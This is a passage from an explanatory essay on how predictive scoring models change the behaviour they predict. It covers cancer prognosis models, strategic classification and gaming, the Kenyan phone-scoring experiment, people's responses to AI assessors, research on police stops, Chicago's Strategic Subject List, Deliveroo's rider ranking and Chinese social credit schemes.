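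Calibration is more informative. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. In the invented example, survival in that group drops to 20%, which anyone who checked would notice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed any treatment decision that affected outcomes. But both helpful and harmful changes can disrupt calibration, and retraining restores it without correcting the harm. The retrained model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and it would be calibrated and stable while the hospital went on withholding treatment from them.

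This evidence comes from proofs and simulations, so it does not show how often hospitals make the mistake. The simulations produced harmful models with a rising AUC without assuming extreme treatment effects. The example also reflects actual practice, since doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *From algorithms to action* (2024), by some of the same researchers, argues that guidelines for validating cancer models do not protect against models that are accurate in testing but harmful in use.

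A model can also stop doctors from learning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a rule that denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. ECMO uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may worsen. If the machines later improve, nobody will find out that these patients could now benefit.

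*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) extends the worry to predictions that change only how an outcome comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, but the patient would have died anyway. The prediction made no difference to the outcome, so it fails Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy. The hospital's records would look the same if treatment could have saved the patient, so the doctors can't use them to tell the two cases apart.

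### Why an organisation might still want stability

Farina and Perdomo value stability because it prevents a loop in which each new model shifts the data and so has to be replaced. An organisation can also test for stability, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, by collecting data under the current model, fitting a new model to them, and checking whether the new one does any better. No such test exists for optimality, because current data generally don't show how people would behave under a model nobody has used.

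Another advantage of the stable score in the worked example is that it matches the compliance rate it produces. At the error-minimising score of 0.375, compliance would be 41%, so retraining the model would raise the score. To keep the lower error, the service would have to keep using a score it knew was too low.

Looking for an optimal model may also mean experimenting on people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a way to reduce this experimentation. An organisation can calculate any untried model's loss on the data it already holds. If that model were used, its loss would differ from the calculated loss by at most Lε times the distance between that model and the current one, so the organisation can rule out some bad models without trying them on anyone. This again requires an upper limit on ε. If ε is known to be small, the stable model, which is within 2Lε/γ of the optimal one, may be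 close enough that the search is not worthwhile.

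## What do people do to improve their scores?

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly people react to a model, but it does not explain why. Strategic classification, a field about five years older than performative prediction, derives the reaction from what a person would gain from a better decision and the effort or expense of getting one. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the idea with a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' house, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Once parents know the rule, they can improve their child's chances by filling the attic with books that nobody reads.

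The paper treats this as what economists call a Stackelberg competition, a game in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people by their features, and each person may then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to the person and rejection −1, so someone facing rejection will make a change only if it costs less than 2. Anyone the rule already accepts does nothing. The institution succeeds when its decision matches what the person's original features merited. It does best by working out how people will respond before it publishes the rule, instead of fitting a rule to old data and retraining after people have adapted.

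### A cut-off and a cost per mark

Suppose a college admits students by a test, with one applicant at every whole mark from 40 to 90. Those who would get 60 or more without special preparation are qualified. Applicants can also drill for the test, which raises their mark but teaches them nothing useful. Each would drill for up to 105 hours to get a place, and each extra mark takes 10 hours, so nobody will drill for more than 10 marks.

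If the college sets the cut-off at 60, the ten applicants between 50 and 59 drill until they reach 60, and the college admits them all by mistake. It can prevent this by raising the cut-off to 70. The applicant at 59 now needs 11 more marks, or 110 hours of drilling, and gives up, as does everyone with a lower score. The ten applicants between 60 and 69 drill until they reach 70, so the college admits all the qualified applicants and nobody else.

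Ten people drill for a total of 550 hours whether the cut-off is 60 or 70. At 60 they are unqualified applicants, while at 70 they are qualified ones who have to spend up to 100 hours each on useless work to get a place they already deserved. The college's accuracy figures would show the improvement from raising the cut-off, but not the hours qualified applicants spent drilling.

Milli and colleagues called this effort the social burden. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) reports that they defined it as the least effort a qualified person would need to be accepted, whether or not the person makes that effort. The 2020 paper counts only the effort that qualified people actually make. The two measures differ if the college sets the cut-off too high, at 75. The five qualified applicants between 60 and 64 now give up, while the ten between 65 and 74 drill. The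 effort actually made is still 550 hours, but the social burden has risen from 550 to 1,200 hours because it includes what the five would have needed.

A higher cut-off works perfectly here because everyone faces the same costs along a single scale. Hardt and colleagues prove a more general result for separable costs, where each set of features has a value and the cost of moving to a higher-valued set is the difference between the two values. An institution that knows these costs can efficiently learn a rule almost as accurate as the best possible. For general costs, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

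Separable costs are a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that they make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. For example, either a student who is good at maths and bad at French could become good at French and bad at maths for free, or a student could make the reverse change for free.

### Gaming and improvement

In the college example, applicants could only game the test. In reality some would study, which the college would want. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when an institution can choose a rule that rewards useful effort most. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the institution sees only the resulting features.

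Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and homework. Students can study, which helps with both, or they can cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, students do best by cheating. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 marks to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so students do best by studying. The same is true for any weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds.

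No weighting works if an hour of studying adds only 1 mark to each. A student could replace that hour with half an hour of cheating and half an hour of copying, and gain 1.5 marks on both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of swap is the only obstacle. If people can replace the desired effort with other effort that produces better features, no rule that rewards better features can prevent it. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features is enough.

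The teacher in this example knows what each action does, but an institution that has only past data often doesn't. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata (2025) distinguishes causal features, which change the outcome when a person changes them, from proxy features, which are only correlated with it. Studying would normally be causal and opening another credit card would not. But the school's data on books fit two explanations equally well. Books at home may help children learn, or educated parents may both buy books and help with homework. Buying books is improvement in the first case and gaming in the second, and a model could predict perfectly from the old data without showing which is true. To find out, the school would have to see what happens to children's results when they have books at home for reasons unrelated to their parents' education. This is why Miller, Milli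 and Hardt, among others in Podimata's survey, use causal graphs to describe the problem.

Some ways of getting a better score are bad for the person who uses them. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's account of a tool that estimates the risk to children in a family partly from the family's use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that parents may avoid these services for fear of being labelled high risk. Such a family may get a lower risk score while its children go without help.

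### Unequal costs

Some people find it harder than others to change their features. Suppose the college has a second group of applicants, also with one at each mark, who work in the evenings and can't pay for coaching. An extra mark takes them 20 hours, so they will drill for at most 5 marks. With the cut-off at 70, the college loses the five qualified members of this group between 60 and 64. If it lowers the cut-off to 65 to let them in, five unqualified applicants from the first group, those between 55 and 59, also drill their way in. Every cut-off from 65 to 70 produces five mistakes, and moving it within that range only changes how many are qualified applicants rejected from the second group and how many are unqualified applicants admitted from the first.

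Paying for the second group's coaching can leave applicants in both groups worse off. Suppose the college has set its cut-off at 65, and free coaching then reduces the drilling the second group needs to 10 hours per mark. Unqualified applicants from both groups can now reach 65, so the college raises the cut-off to 70. Only the college gains, because it no longer makes any mistakes. The qualified applicants in the second group, who were all getting in before, now drill for 550 hours in total instead of 300, and those in the first group drill for 550 instead of 150.

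Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan similarly found that subsidies can harm disadvantaged groups when they help people change their features without becoming better qualified, according to a Microsoft Research article about *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making When Individuals Invest Rationally* (2020). The 2020 paper studies subsidies for real qualifications, such as tuition at a good school, and finds that in the long run they raise the share of the disadvantaged group that is qualified.

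### When a cut-off removes the reason to try

Drilling is wasted effort, but a cut-off can also discourage useful effort. Suppose that becoming qualified takes 60 hours of study, that a place is still worth 105 hours, and that nobody gets in without studying. If a student who studies has an 80% chance of admission, the expected benefit is 84 hours, so studying is worthwhile. If a higher cut-off reduces the chance to 50%, the expected benefit falls to 52.5 hours, and the student is better off not studying.

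A cut-off score can discourage people from improving, and their results can then lead an institution to raise the cut-off. Microsoft Research describes a hypothetical university that admits students by their score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Qualified students in one group score above 1200, and those in another score above 1500. The university starts with a single cut-off of 1400, which turns away some qualified students from the first group and so gives that group less reason to study. The next year, fewer of the applicants scoring between 1200 and 1500 are qualified. The university then raises the cut-off to 1500, which gives the first group even less reason to study. The university's data now support the higher cut-off, although more of these students would have been qualified if the first cut-off had been lower.

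The underlying model comes from the economists Coate and Loury, who used it in 1993 to study affirmative action. The 2020 paper extends it to the many features that machine learning uses. It finds that when no single rule suits every group, there tend to be several stable rules, each favouring a different group. A separate cut-off for each group would solve this in the SAT example. But where features predict qualification imperfectly, separate rules can trap a group that starts with few qualified members, because the university's low expectations of the group then determine its rule. A joint rule might have raised the group's qualification rate over time. These results depend on the model's assumption that students know their chances and base their decisions on them.

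### Paying Kenyans to fool an app

Very few studies have measured how people respond to a real scoring rule. The most thorough is a field experiment in Nairobi, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) describe in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded how they used their phones, though not the content of their calls or messages. The app imitated those that many Kenyans use to borrow money, which score applicants using similar data. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash for particular scores instead.

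The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks they paid a participant a small amount for each instance of one randomly chosen behaviour, such as sending a text or calling someone during working hours. People changed the behaviour they were paid for, some behaviours much more easily than others. Texts were easier to increase than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the app found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

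In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, roughly ten dollars at the time, if it classified them as high earners or as having some other characteristic. It used a standard statistical rule for some participants and a "strategy-robust" rule for others, which allowed for the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour. Under the standard income rule, participants earned 0.625 cents for each call they made and lost 0.395 cents for each text they sent. Under the robust rule, they earned almost as much for a call but lost only 0.107 cents for a text, because texts were easy to cut back. The researchers also randomly varied whether participants saw the formula or learned only which characteristic it was meant to predict.

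In the updated analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), disclosing the formula made the standard rule perform 23% worse (standard error 5.9 percentage points), but the robust rule only 9.3% worse (4.2 points). Lenders often defend secrecy by saying that borrowers would game a published rule. This result suggests that a lender could publish a robust rule and lose much less accuracy than it fears. However, making more calls that week did not raise anyone's income, so the experiment tested gaming rather than improvement. Phone use also explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

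Participants who saw the income formula made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than in weeks without a reward, as the theory predicts. Those who knew only that the app was looking for high earners made about 7 fewer calls and sent about 14 more texts, which would have lowered their payment. The standard errors are about as large as these differences, so the figures don't show that people guessed wrongly, but they give some reason to doubt that people who don't know a rule will change their behaviour in the way it rewards.

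### Guessing what an AI wants

Most people who face a score have never seen its formula. Theorists have begun to allow for this. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), for example, models people who are unsure of both the scoring rule and which features affect which others. Podimata notes that no standard model of partial information has emerged. Experiments suggest that people who don't know the formula rely on general beliefs about machines.

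*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Most of them made, or imagined making, an application after learning that either an AI or a human would assess it. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. In one study, 1,138 people twice described how they approach tasks, at least four days apart. On a seven-point scale, where 7 is the most analytical, their average scores in the first round were 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment.

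The cause seems to be a belief that AI values analysis over feeling. When participants were asked why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the difference between AI and human assessment disappeared. Telling them that a human would make the final decision after an AI had screened them only reduced the difference.

Most of these measures are questionnaire answers, but two studies came closer to a real application. Freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 when they applied for an event-planning job with an AI assessor, compared with 4.02 when the assessor was human. The researchers could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement. In a randomised study, people competing for a place in a paid research pool ranked eight of their own attributes, and they again put the analytical ones higher when the assessor was an algorithm, though the effect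 was small. None of these results shows that applicants improved their chances. Emphasising analytical attributes would have hurt their chances if the AI gave higher scores for intuition or for an accurate self-description.

Language models can now grade essays and cover letters, so people may try to guess what scores well with a model. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. The workers were not applicants, but they were competing, because each caption ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar. Half of the workers learned that ChatGPT would rank the captions, and half that a graduate student would. Both kinds of grader then marked every caption out of 9.

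| | Writing for ChatGPT | Writing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Average time per caption, in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from humans | 5.07 | 4.97 |

The two kinds of grader therefore disagreed about which group had done better. The human graders gave more credit for length than ChatGPT did and also preferred captions with pasted text. When Almog and colleagues compare captions of equal length, both kinds of grader favour those written for a human grader, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. That comparison is open to question because the choice of grader also affected how much people wrote, and adjusting for length removes that part of the effect.

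The difference in pasting is easier to interpret, since pasted text usually means outside help. Workers with a human grader also said that a high grade would please them more, so those writing for ChatGPT may have cared less. The experiment used GPT-4o in November 2024, and people may think differently about AI graders now.

### People who don't pursue a better score

Podimata notes that almost all work on strategic classification assumes people choose the best available response to the rule. In the game Hardt and colleagues define, a person facing rejection either makes a change that gets them accepted or changes nothing. Theorists can relax this assumption by modelling people as mistaken about the rule, which would cover an applicant who plays up the wrong qualities for an AI. They can also explain a student who stops studying because it is no longer worth it. But both the applicant and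 the student are still trying to get the best result they can for their effort.

The tenant with the leak rings every day, shouts at a clerk and then stops answering letters. This takes effort, at least at first, and lowers the tenant's score. The calls may still fit the theory, if the tenant wants the leak fixed and accepts a lower score in order to be heard. That explanation is less convincing when the tenant shouts after the office has closed the case, or ignores a letter offering a repair. What the tenant gains or loses from the score itself would not predict either.

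## Do people singled out by the police go on to behave worse?

The invented tenant with the leak behaved worse after the housing office turned down an urgent request. Criminologists have followed up many people whom police stopped in the street, and their studies can help show whether real people react this way. Arrest records alone can't answer the question, because officers who watch someone more closely will catch more of what that person does. Most of the researchers discussed here therefore asked people what they had done, including things the police never found out about.

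Theories of crime differ on whether being stopped by the police leads people to offend more or less. According to deterrence theory, a stop makes people think they are more likely to get caught, so they offend less. This may apply to the person stopped and to anyone who hears about the stop.

Three other theories predict that the person will offend more. In labelling theory, official attention marks someone out as a delinquent. Employers, schools and law-abiding friends may then keep their distance, and the person may come to accept the label. Robert Agnew's general strain theory (1992) attributes the extra offending to the anger and distress that stressful events cause. According to Lawrence Sherman's defiance theory (1993), a punishment that seems unfair can provoke more offending, especially from someone who has weak ties to the community and refuses to feel ashamed.

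A rise in offending after a police stop would be evidence against deterrence, but it wouldn't show whether stigma, distress or a sense of injustice was responsible, because all three could affect the same person. To tell them apart, researchers also have to measure what happens between the stop and the offence.

### Four surveys of teenage boys

Del Toro, Lloyd and colleagues (2019), in *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops*, followed boys at six public high schools in heavily policed neighbourhoods of a large city in the southern United States. The boys filled in a survey every six months from autumn 2013, when they were about 15, to spring 2015. They reported how often police had stopped them on foot in the previous six months, how distressed they had felt, and how often they had done any of 15 delinquent things, such as stealing something worth more than $50. Of the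 645 boys in the analysis, most were Latino or Black, and 40% reported at least one stop.

Boys who reported more police stops in one survey went on to report more delinquency six, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers allowed for the boys' earlier reports of delinquency. The effect was small. One extra point on the five-point scale for stops went with 0.05 extra points on the three-point scale for delinquency. The effect was stronger for boys who were younger when police first stopped them. It also held for boys with a record of delinquency, who had the most delinquent behaviour to deter.

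Strain theory predicts that stops raise distress and that distress then raises delinquency, and both steps appeared in the data. Del Toro and colleagues put the effect through distress at 0.01 and the direct effect at 0.05, so distress would account for about a sixth of the total. Even that share may be too high, because multiplying the coefficients of the two steps (0.05 and 0.04), the usual way to calculate an indirect effect, gives only 0.002, or about 4% of the total. Most of the association must have some other explanation, which could be stigma, a sense of injustice or something the surveys missed.

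Delinquent boys may attract the police. The researchers found no significant link between delinquency in one survey and stops in the next. But in the simpler of their models, the estimate was positive (0.15, with a standard error of 0.08) and only just missed the usual threshold for significance, so the result doesn't rule out some effect. A change between surveys, such as a new group of friends, could also have increased both stops and delinquency.

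Only 158 of the 645 boys took part in all four surveys. Those who dropped out after the first survey had reported more stops and more delinquency than those who stayed, so the study is least informative about the boys police stopped most.

### Less crime in the area, more among the people stopped

Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues (2023), in *Police stops to reduce crime*, reviewed 40 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. Some of the studies compared places and others compared people. Crime fell by 13% in areas where police made more stops, relative to areas where they made fewer or none (95% confidence interval 9% to 16%). But people whom police had stopped were worse off than people they had not:

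| Outcome | Difference for people stopped | 95% confidence interval | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a mental health problem | 46% higher | 24% to 72% | 8 |
| Odds of a physical health problem | 36% higher | 14% to 62% | 4 |
| Attitude to the police, in standard deviations | 0.38 lower | 0.17 to 0.59 | 9 |
| Self-reported delinquency, in standard deviations | 0.30 higher | 0.12 to 0.48 | 4 |

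A 46% rise in the odds is smaller than it sounds. It would raise the share of a group with a mental health problem from 20% to about 27%, for example. The difference in delinquency (g = 0.30) is also modest, though larger than the effect Del Toro and colleagues found. The review excluded their study from its calculations because it measured stops on a scale instead of comparing boys who had been stopped with boys who hadn't, so the two results are separate evidence.

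Crime can fall in an area even if the people police stop there offend more, because they are only some of the people who might commit crimes there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would commit 1,000 offences in a year. Police stop 100 of them, who would have committed 200 of the offences. Contrary to deterrence theory, these 100 people now commit 15% more, or 230. The other 900 see the police and, as the theory predicts, cut their offences by a fifth, from 800 to 640. Total offences fall by 13%, to 870.

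The two sets of studies also measured different things. The studies of places used official data, such as crime reports and calls to the police, and usually followed an area for a year or less while the extra stops were still going on. The studies of people used their own reports of delinquency, including drug use, which the police may never hear about and which may happen elsewhere. Petersen and colleagues found no sign overall that crime moved to neighbouring areas, but that result depended heavily on one large New York study, and three of the four estimates suggested that crime did move.

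The evidence that stops cause the harm is weaker than the evidence that the two are associated. The only randomised trial in the review assigned extra foot patrols to some of 120 police beats in Philadelphia. It randomised places, not people, so it can't show what a stop does to the person stopped. Many of the other studies surveyed people only once, which makes it hard to tell whether the harm came after the stop. People who were already anxious or hostile to the police may have been more likely to be stopped.

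The research on delinquency is better in this respect. Wiley and colleagues, for example, used a first survey to match pupils who were equally likely to be stopped, recorded stops in later surveys, and measured delinquency over the following six months. Even so, researchers can't easily match people on everything that brings them into contact with the police, such as where they spend their evenings. When Petersen and colleagues reran the delinquency analysis with every available estimate, the difference was 0.26 and no longer quite significant (p = 0.06), although four samples are too few for that method to be reliable.

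People who had been stopped had a lower opinion of the police, as defiance theory would predict. The review doesn't test whether the people who felt most wronged were the ones who went on to offend.

### First contact with the police in Zurich

Most of this research comes from the United States, and a Swiss study had a different result. *Assessing the Effect of First-time Police Contact on Internalizing Problems Among Youth* (Nivette, Bechtiger and colleagues, 2024) used surveys of young people in Zurich at six ages from 11 to 24. It compared 454 who first had contact with the police over some wrongdoing between the surveys at 11 and 20 with 899 who never reported such contact. Common reasons for the contact were fare-dodging, under-age drinking or smoking, cannabis and theft.

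The researchers measured how much each person's anxiety and depression changed after the contact, then subtracted the change over the same period among those with no contact. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the contact. On a five-point scale, the contact lowered anxiety and depression by an average of 0.08 points (confidence interval −0.19 to 0.03). This effect was not significant, and the interval suggests that any harmful effect was probably small. The young people thought the police were less fair and trustworthy afterwards, but that change faded.

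In strain theory, the distress has to come first, so this result counts against the theory, at least in Zurich. The result doesn't show that contact left offending unchanged, because the researchers used delinquency only to make the groups comparable. The surveys were also two to four years apart, so distress lasting a few months could have passed before the next one.

Nivette and colleagues suggest that the Zurich findings differ from American ones because Swiss juvenile justice favours education and minimal intervention, health care is easier to get, and young people may face fewer intrusive stops. The reason for the contact may also matter. In Zurich it was about something the young person had allegedly done, whereas in the southern American city boys who reported little delinquency were about as likely to be stopped as those who reported more. If defiance theory is right, stops that look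 arbitrary should do more damage, but neither study tested this directly.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

None of these studies followed people selected by a score. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, evaluated the first version of a score that the Chicago Police Department used to select people. The score estimated a person's risk of being murdered by counting the people arrested with them in the past five years who had later been killed. It also counted victims linked to them indirectly, through someone who had been arrested with both. In March 2013 the department used the scores and its own intelligence to put 426 people on its Strategic Subject List, and sent the names to district commanders.

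The commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the list. Most told their officers to contact the people on it, by visiting them at home or approaching them if they saw them. Only one of the 22 districts ran a formal programme, in which the commander and a charity worker visited people to warn them that they were in danger. In the other districts, a prediction that someone might be killed mainly brought more police attention.

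Saunders and colleagues compared the people on the list with others who had similar scores, arrest histories and backgrounds. Choosing at random whom to list would have shown the effect of listing most clearly, but the department would not do it. Over the next year, officers were about 50% more likely to record a contact with listed people. Listed people were no less likely to be shot or murdered. Their overall chance of arrest did not differ significantly either, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

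That last figure rests on nine arrested people from the list and five from the matched group. Listing may have made people more violent, as labelling or defiance theory might predict. Or detectives may have looked at the list when they had a shooting to solve, which is what the department told the researchers. In that case the list changed who was caught, not how people behaved. The dates of the shootings might have helped decide between these explanations, but the records gave a date for only five of the nine listed people, and one of those five shootings took place before the list existed.

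Saunders and colleagues think the detectives' work is the more likely explanation for the extra arrests. Extra contact with officers did not account for them, and the researchers found no sign in their interviews or press reports of a surge in shootings by people on the list. They do not rule out that being listed made some people behave worse. Nobody surveyed the listed people about their own behaviour, so arrests are the only evidence.

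The department was already using the fifth version of its model when RAND published this evaluation. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that later versions scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, for any offence, and estimated their risk of either shooting someone or being shot. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. Any officer could look up the scores, and arrest reports mentioned them from 2015 on. One district commander thought about 95% of the people scored were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed 16.3% as members.

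These versions could have turned police attention into higher scores. An arrest counted towards the score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. A score could also lead to a visit offering social services, after which the person might face harsher charges if arrested again. The Inspector General did not measure whether scores rose in this way. They could not have risen between August 2016 and January 2019, because the department failed to update them during that time. The department shut the programme down in November 2019, and in January 2020 the Inspector General issued an advisory that judged the scores unreliable.

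### What carries over to automated systems

Officers, not algorithms, chose most of the people stopped in these studies. The findings can still apply to a system that tells officers whom to stop, because someone stopped in the street seldom knows how the police picked them. If officers behave the same way in both cases, the people they stop have no obvious reason to react differently. But an officer who has just read that a person is high-risk may be more aggressive, and none of this research measures how that would affect the person's later behaviour.

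Officers using a ranked list may also return to the same people more often than they would on their own judgement. The association Del Toro and colleagues found grows with the number of stops, so repeatedly stopping the same people could do more harm than spreading the same number of stops across many people. This concern is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that it happens.

If stops do make people offend more, a system that learns from arrests would have trouble detecting the effect. Suppose a listed person used to commit 10 offences a year and was arrested for one of them. Extra police attention raises the offences to 11 and doubles the share that lead to arrest, so the record shows an average of 2.2 arrests a year. It would have shown two if the person's behaviour hadn't changed. The system would count all the extra arrests as confirming the high score, although most of them come from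 closer watching and the rest from the person's reaction to it.

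## What happens when protest or distress itself lowers a score?

A police force has good reason to record an offence even if a police stop helped to provoke it. It is less clear why a housing office should penalise a tenant for complaining, or why a delivery company should penalise a rider for going on strike. Such a reaction can lower a person's score if the model uses it as an input, if the model is trained to predict it, or if it leaves a gap in the data.

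### Input, outcome or gap

A complaint, a missed appointment or an agitated tone is an input when the model uses it to predict something else. Suppose a housing office has 200 tenants, half of whom pay their rent reliably. It refuses urgent repairs to 20 of the reliable payers and 80 of the unreliable ones. In each group, 30% of the tenants it refuses shout at a clerk, and nobody else shouts.

Among all the tenants, unreliable payers are four times as likely to shout as reliable ones (24% against 6%). But among the tenants the office refused, 80% are unreliable payers whether they shout or not, so the shouting shows only that the office refused a repair, which it already knew. If the office treats the shouting as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four, a refused tenant's chance of being an unreliable payer will appear to rise from 80% to 94%. A model fitted to data that included the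 refusals would give the shouting no weight, but a points system that deducts a fixed amount for "abusive" behaviour would count the same evidence twice.

If the office trains a model to predict the "abusive" entries themselves, the tenants' reactions become the outcome. In this example, 30% of the refused tenants have such an entry and none of the others do. The best predictor is then whatever led the office to refuse people before, so the new model will largely reproduce the old score. Adding the refusals to the data doesn't solve this, because the model would use them to predict the entries.

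An outcome can also be accurate but misleading. In the worked example, a score of 0.3 correctly described what the person did without help, but not what they would have done with help.

When people withdraw, the organisation has to decide how to interpret their silence. If a tenant stops reporting leaks, the office could record that the home has no problems or that the tenant fails to engage, and both could be wrong. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, point out that people whom a system rates as untrustworthy get fewer chances to show otherwise. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and lenders face it too.

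People can also dispute a system's output without saying so. Knowles and colleagues describe how the British Post Office's faulty accounting software reported shortfalls at some branches. Many of the people running those branches covered the shortfalls with their own money because they knew nobody would believe them over the software. In the accounts, such a payment could easily look like an admission.

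### Deliveroo's rider ranking

In one well-documented case, protest lowered the scores of Italian riders for the food delivery company Deliveroo, who could book work sessions through an app. Three trade unions in Bologna sued the company in December 2019. The court's order of 31 December 2020, published as Tribunale di Bologna (2021), describes the system in detail.

Each Monday, Deliveroo opened the booking calendar for the following week in three stages. The 15% of riders with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00, and everyone else from 17:00, when only leftover sessions remained. Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions and had been in all three groups, estimated that a rider could book up to 40 hours a week in the 11:00 group, 13 to 17 in the 15:00 group, and one or two in the 17:00 group. Deliveroo's own witness agreed that riders who booked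 first had more choice.

The statistics combined two indices, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation depended on how often a rider was available at peak times, from 20:00 to 22:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. According to the unions, the statistics covered the last 14 days for which the rider had booked work and not cancelled in time. Deliveroo never told the court the exact formula.

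Riders on strike do not log in, so striking during a booked session lowered their reliability score, and striking at a weekend peak could also lower their participation score. Being ill or staying home with a sick child had the same effect. Deliveroo replied that these riders could log in and then turn down every order. But the app only let riders log in from inside the delivery zone, so strikers would have had to turn up for work and sick riders would have had to leave home.

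Riders could cancel at least 24 hours ahead without harming their statistics, but strikers who did so would have given the company time to replace them. The two sides disagreed about the effect of later cancellations, which the court found could lower at least the participation index. Prisco testified that late cancellations had reduced his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the 15:00 group to the 17:00 group.

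Because the groups were fixed shares of all riders, a strike harmed its participants most when few riders joined. If every rider with a booking had struck on the same Saturday, their order relative to one another would have changed little, but a rider who struck while the others worked would have fallen behind them. Dublin Inquirer's *Does the Deliveroo App Undermine Workers' Safety and Solidarity?* quotes an organiser on a similar pressure in Ireland, who said that when riders logged off to strike, the app automatically raised the pay of those still working from €3 to as much as €4.50 a delivery.

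### The Bologna ruling

The court found that Deliveroo had discriminated indirectly, meaning that an apparently neutral rule had put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian law protects people's "personal convictions", and the court counted trade-union activity among these. In the court's words, the platform "does not know and does not want to know" why a rider was absent, so its rule treated a rider who was ill or on strike exactly like one who missed a session for a trivial reason.

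Deliveroo staff could use a program to restore a rider's statistics if an accident prevented the rider from working consecutive shifts or if the platform crashed. These two exceptions weakened the company's case, because the court concluded from them that Deliveroo could have excused other absences and had chosen not to.

Once the unions had presented enough evidence to suggest discrimination, Deliveroo had to prove that the rule had a legitimate aim and that its means were appropriate and necessary. Deliveroo argued that the riders were self-employed and that booking was optional, since they could also log in without one. The court answered that anti-discrimination law covered riders even if they were self-employed, and that bookings could fill most of the available sessions.

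The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. None of the money went to individual riders, because nobody could identify those who had lost work. The court could not order Deliveroo to stop using the system, because the company had already dropped it on 2 November 2020. VICE's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm* quotes a spokesperson who called the system "a historic optional booking model" and said Deliveroo was not currently using it in Italy or any other market.

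*Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo* (Fernandez Sanchez, 2021) describes the ruling as the first by a European court to question how an algorithm manages workers. Deliveroo told the court that Frank, its software for assigning orders, had nothing to do with the ranking. The ruling gives better evidence of how the rule worked than of how much it harmed riders, because the court used a summary procedure and the law did not require the unions to name anyone who had lost shifts. *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) accordingly calls the system "potentially discriminatory".

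### Petitioning and social credit in China

At least one Chinese city explicitly penalised complaints, whereas Deliveroo's rule did not mention strikes. Petitioning, which means taking a grievance to a government office, is legal in China, though local officials often discourage it. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, summarises a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of a city they call Meritown.

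Under Meritown's 2019 regulation, every adult started with 1,000 points, and 389 rules added or deducted points or changed a person's letter grade. Seventy-one "severe" offences lowered the grade immediately, including about a dozen political offences that involved petitioning the local government. People with the lowest grade faced police monitoring. Petitioning is poor evidence of dishonesty, and the local government that received the petitions also ran the scoring system.

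About 330 Chinese cities existed, and 19 of them had schemes of this type. The brief does not say how many of those 19 penalised petitioning, so it does not show that the practice was widespread. *China's social credit score*, Brussee's article for the German research institute MERICS, names one other city, Suining, which "reportedly" deducted points for petitions. Many cities never put their plans for scoring people into effect.

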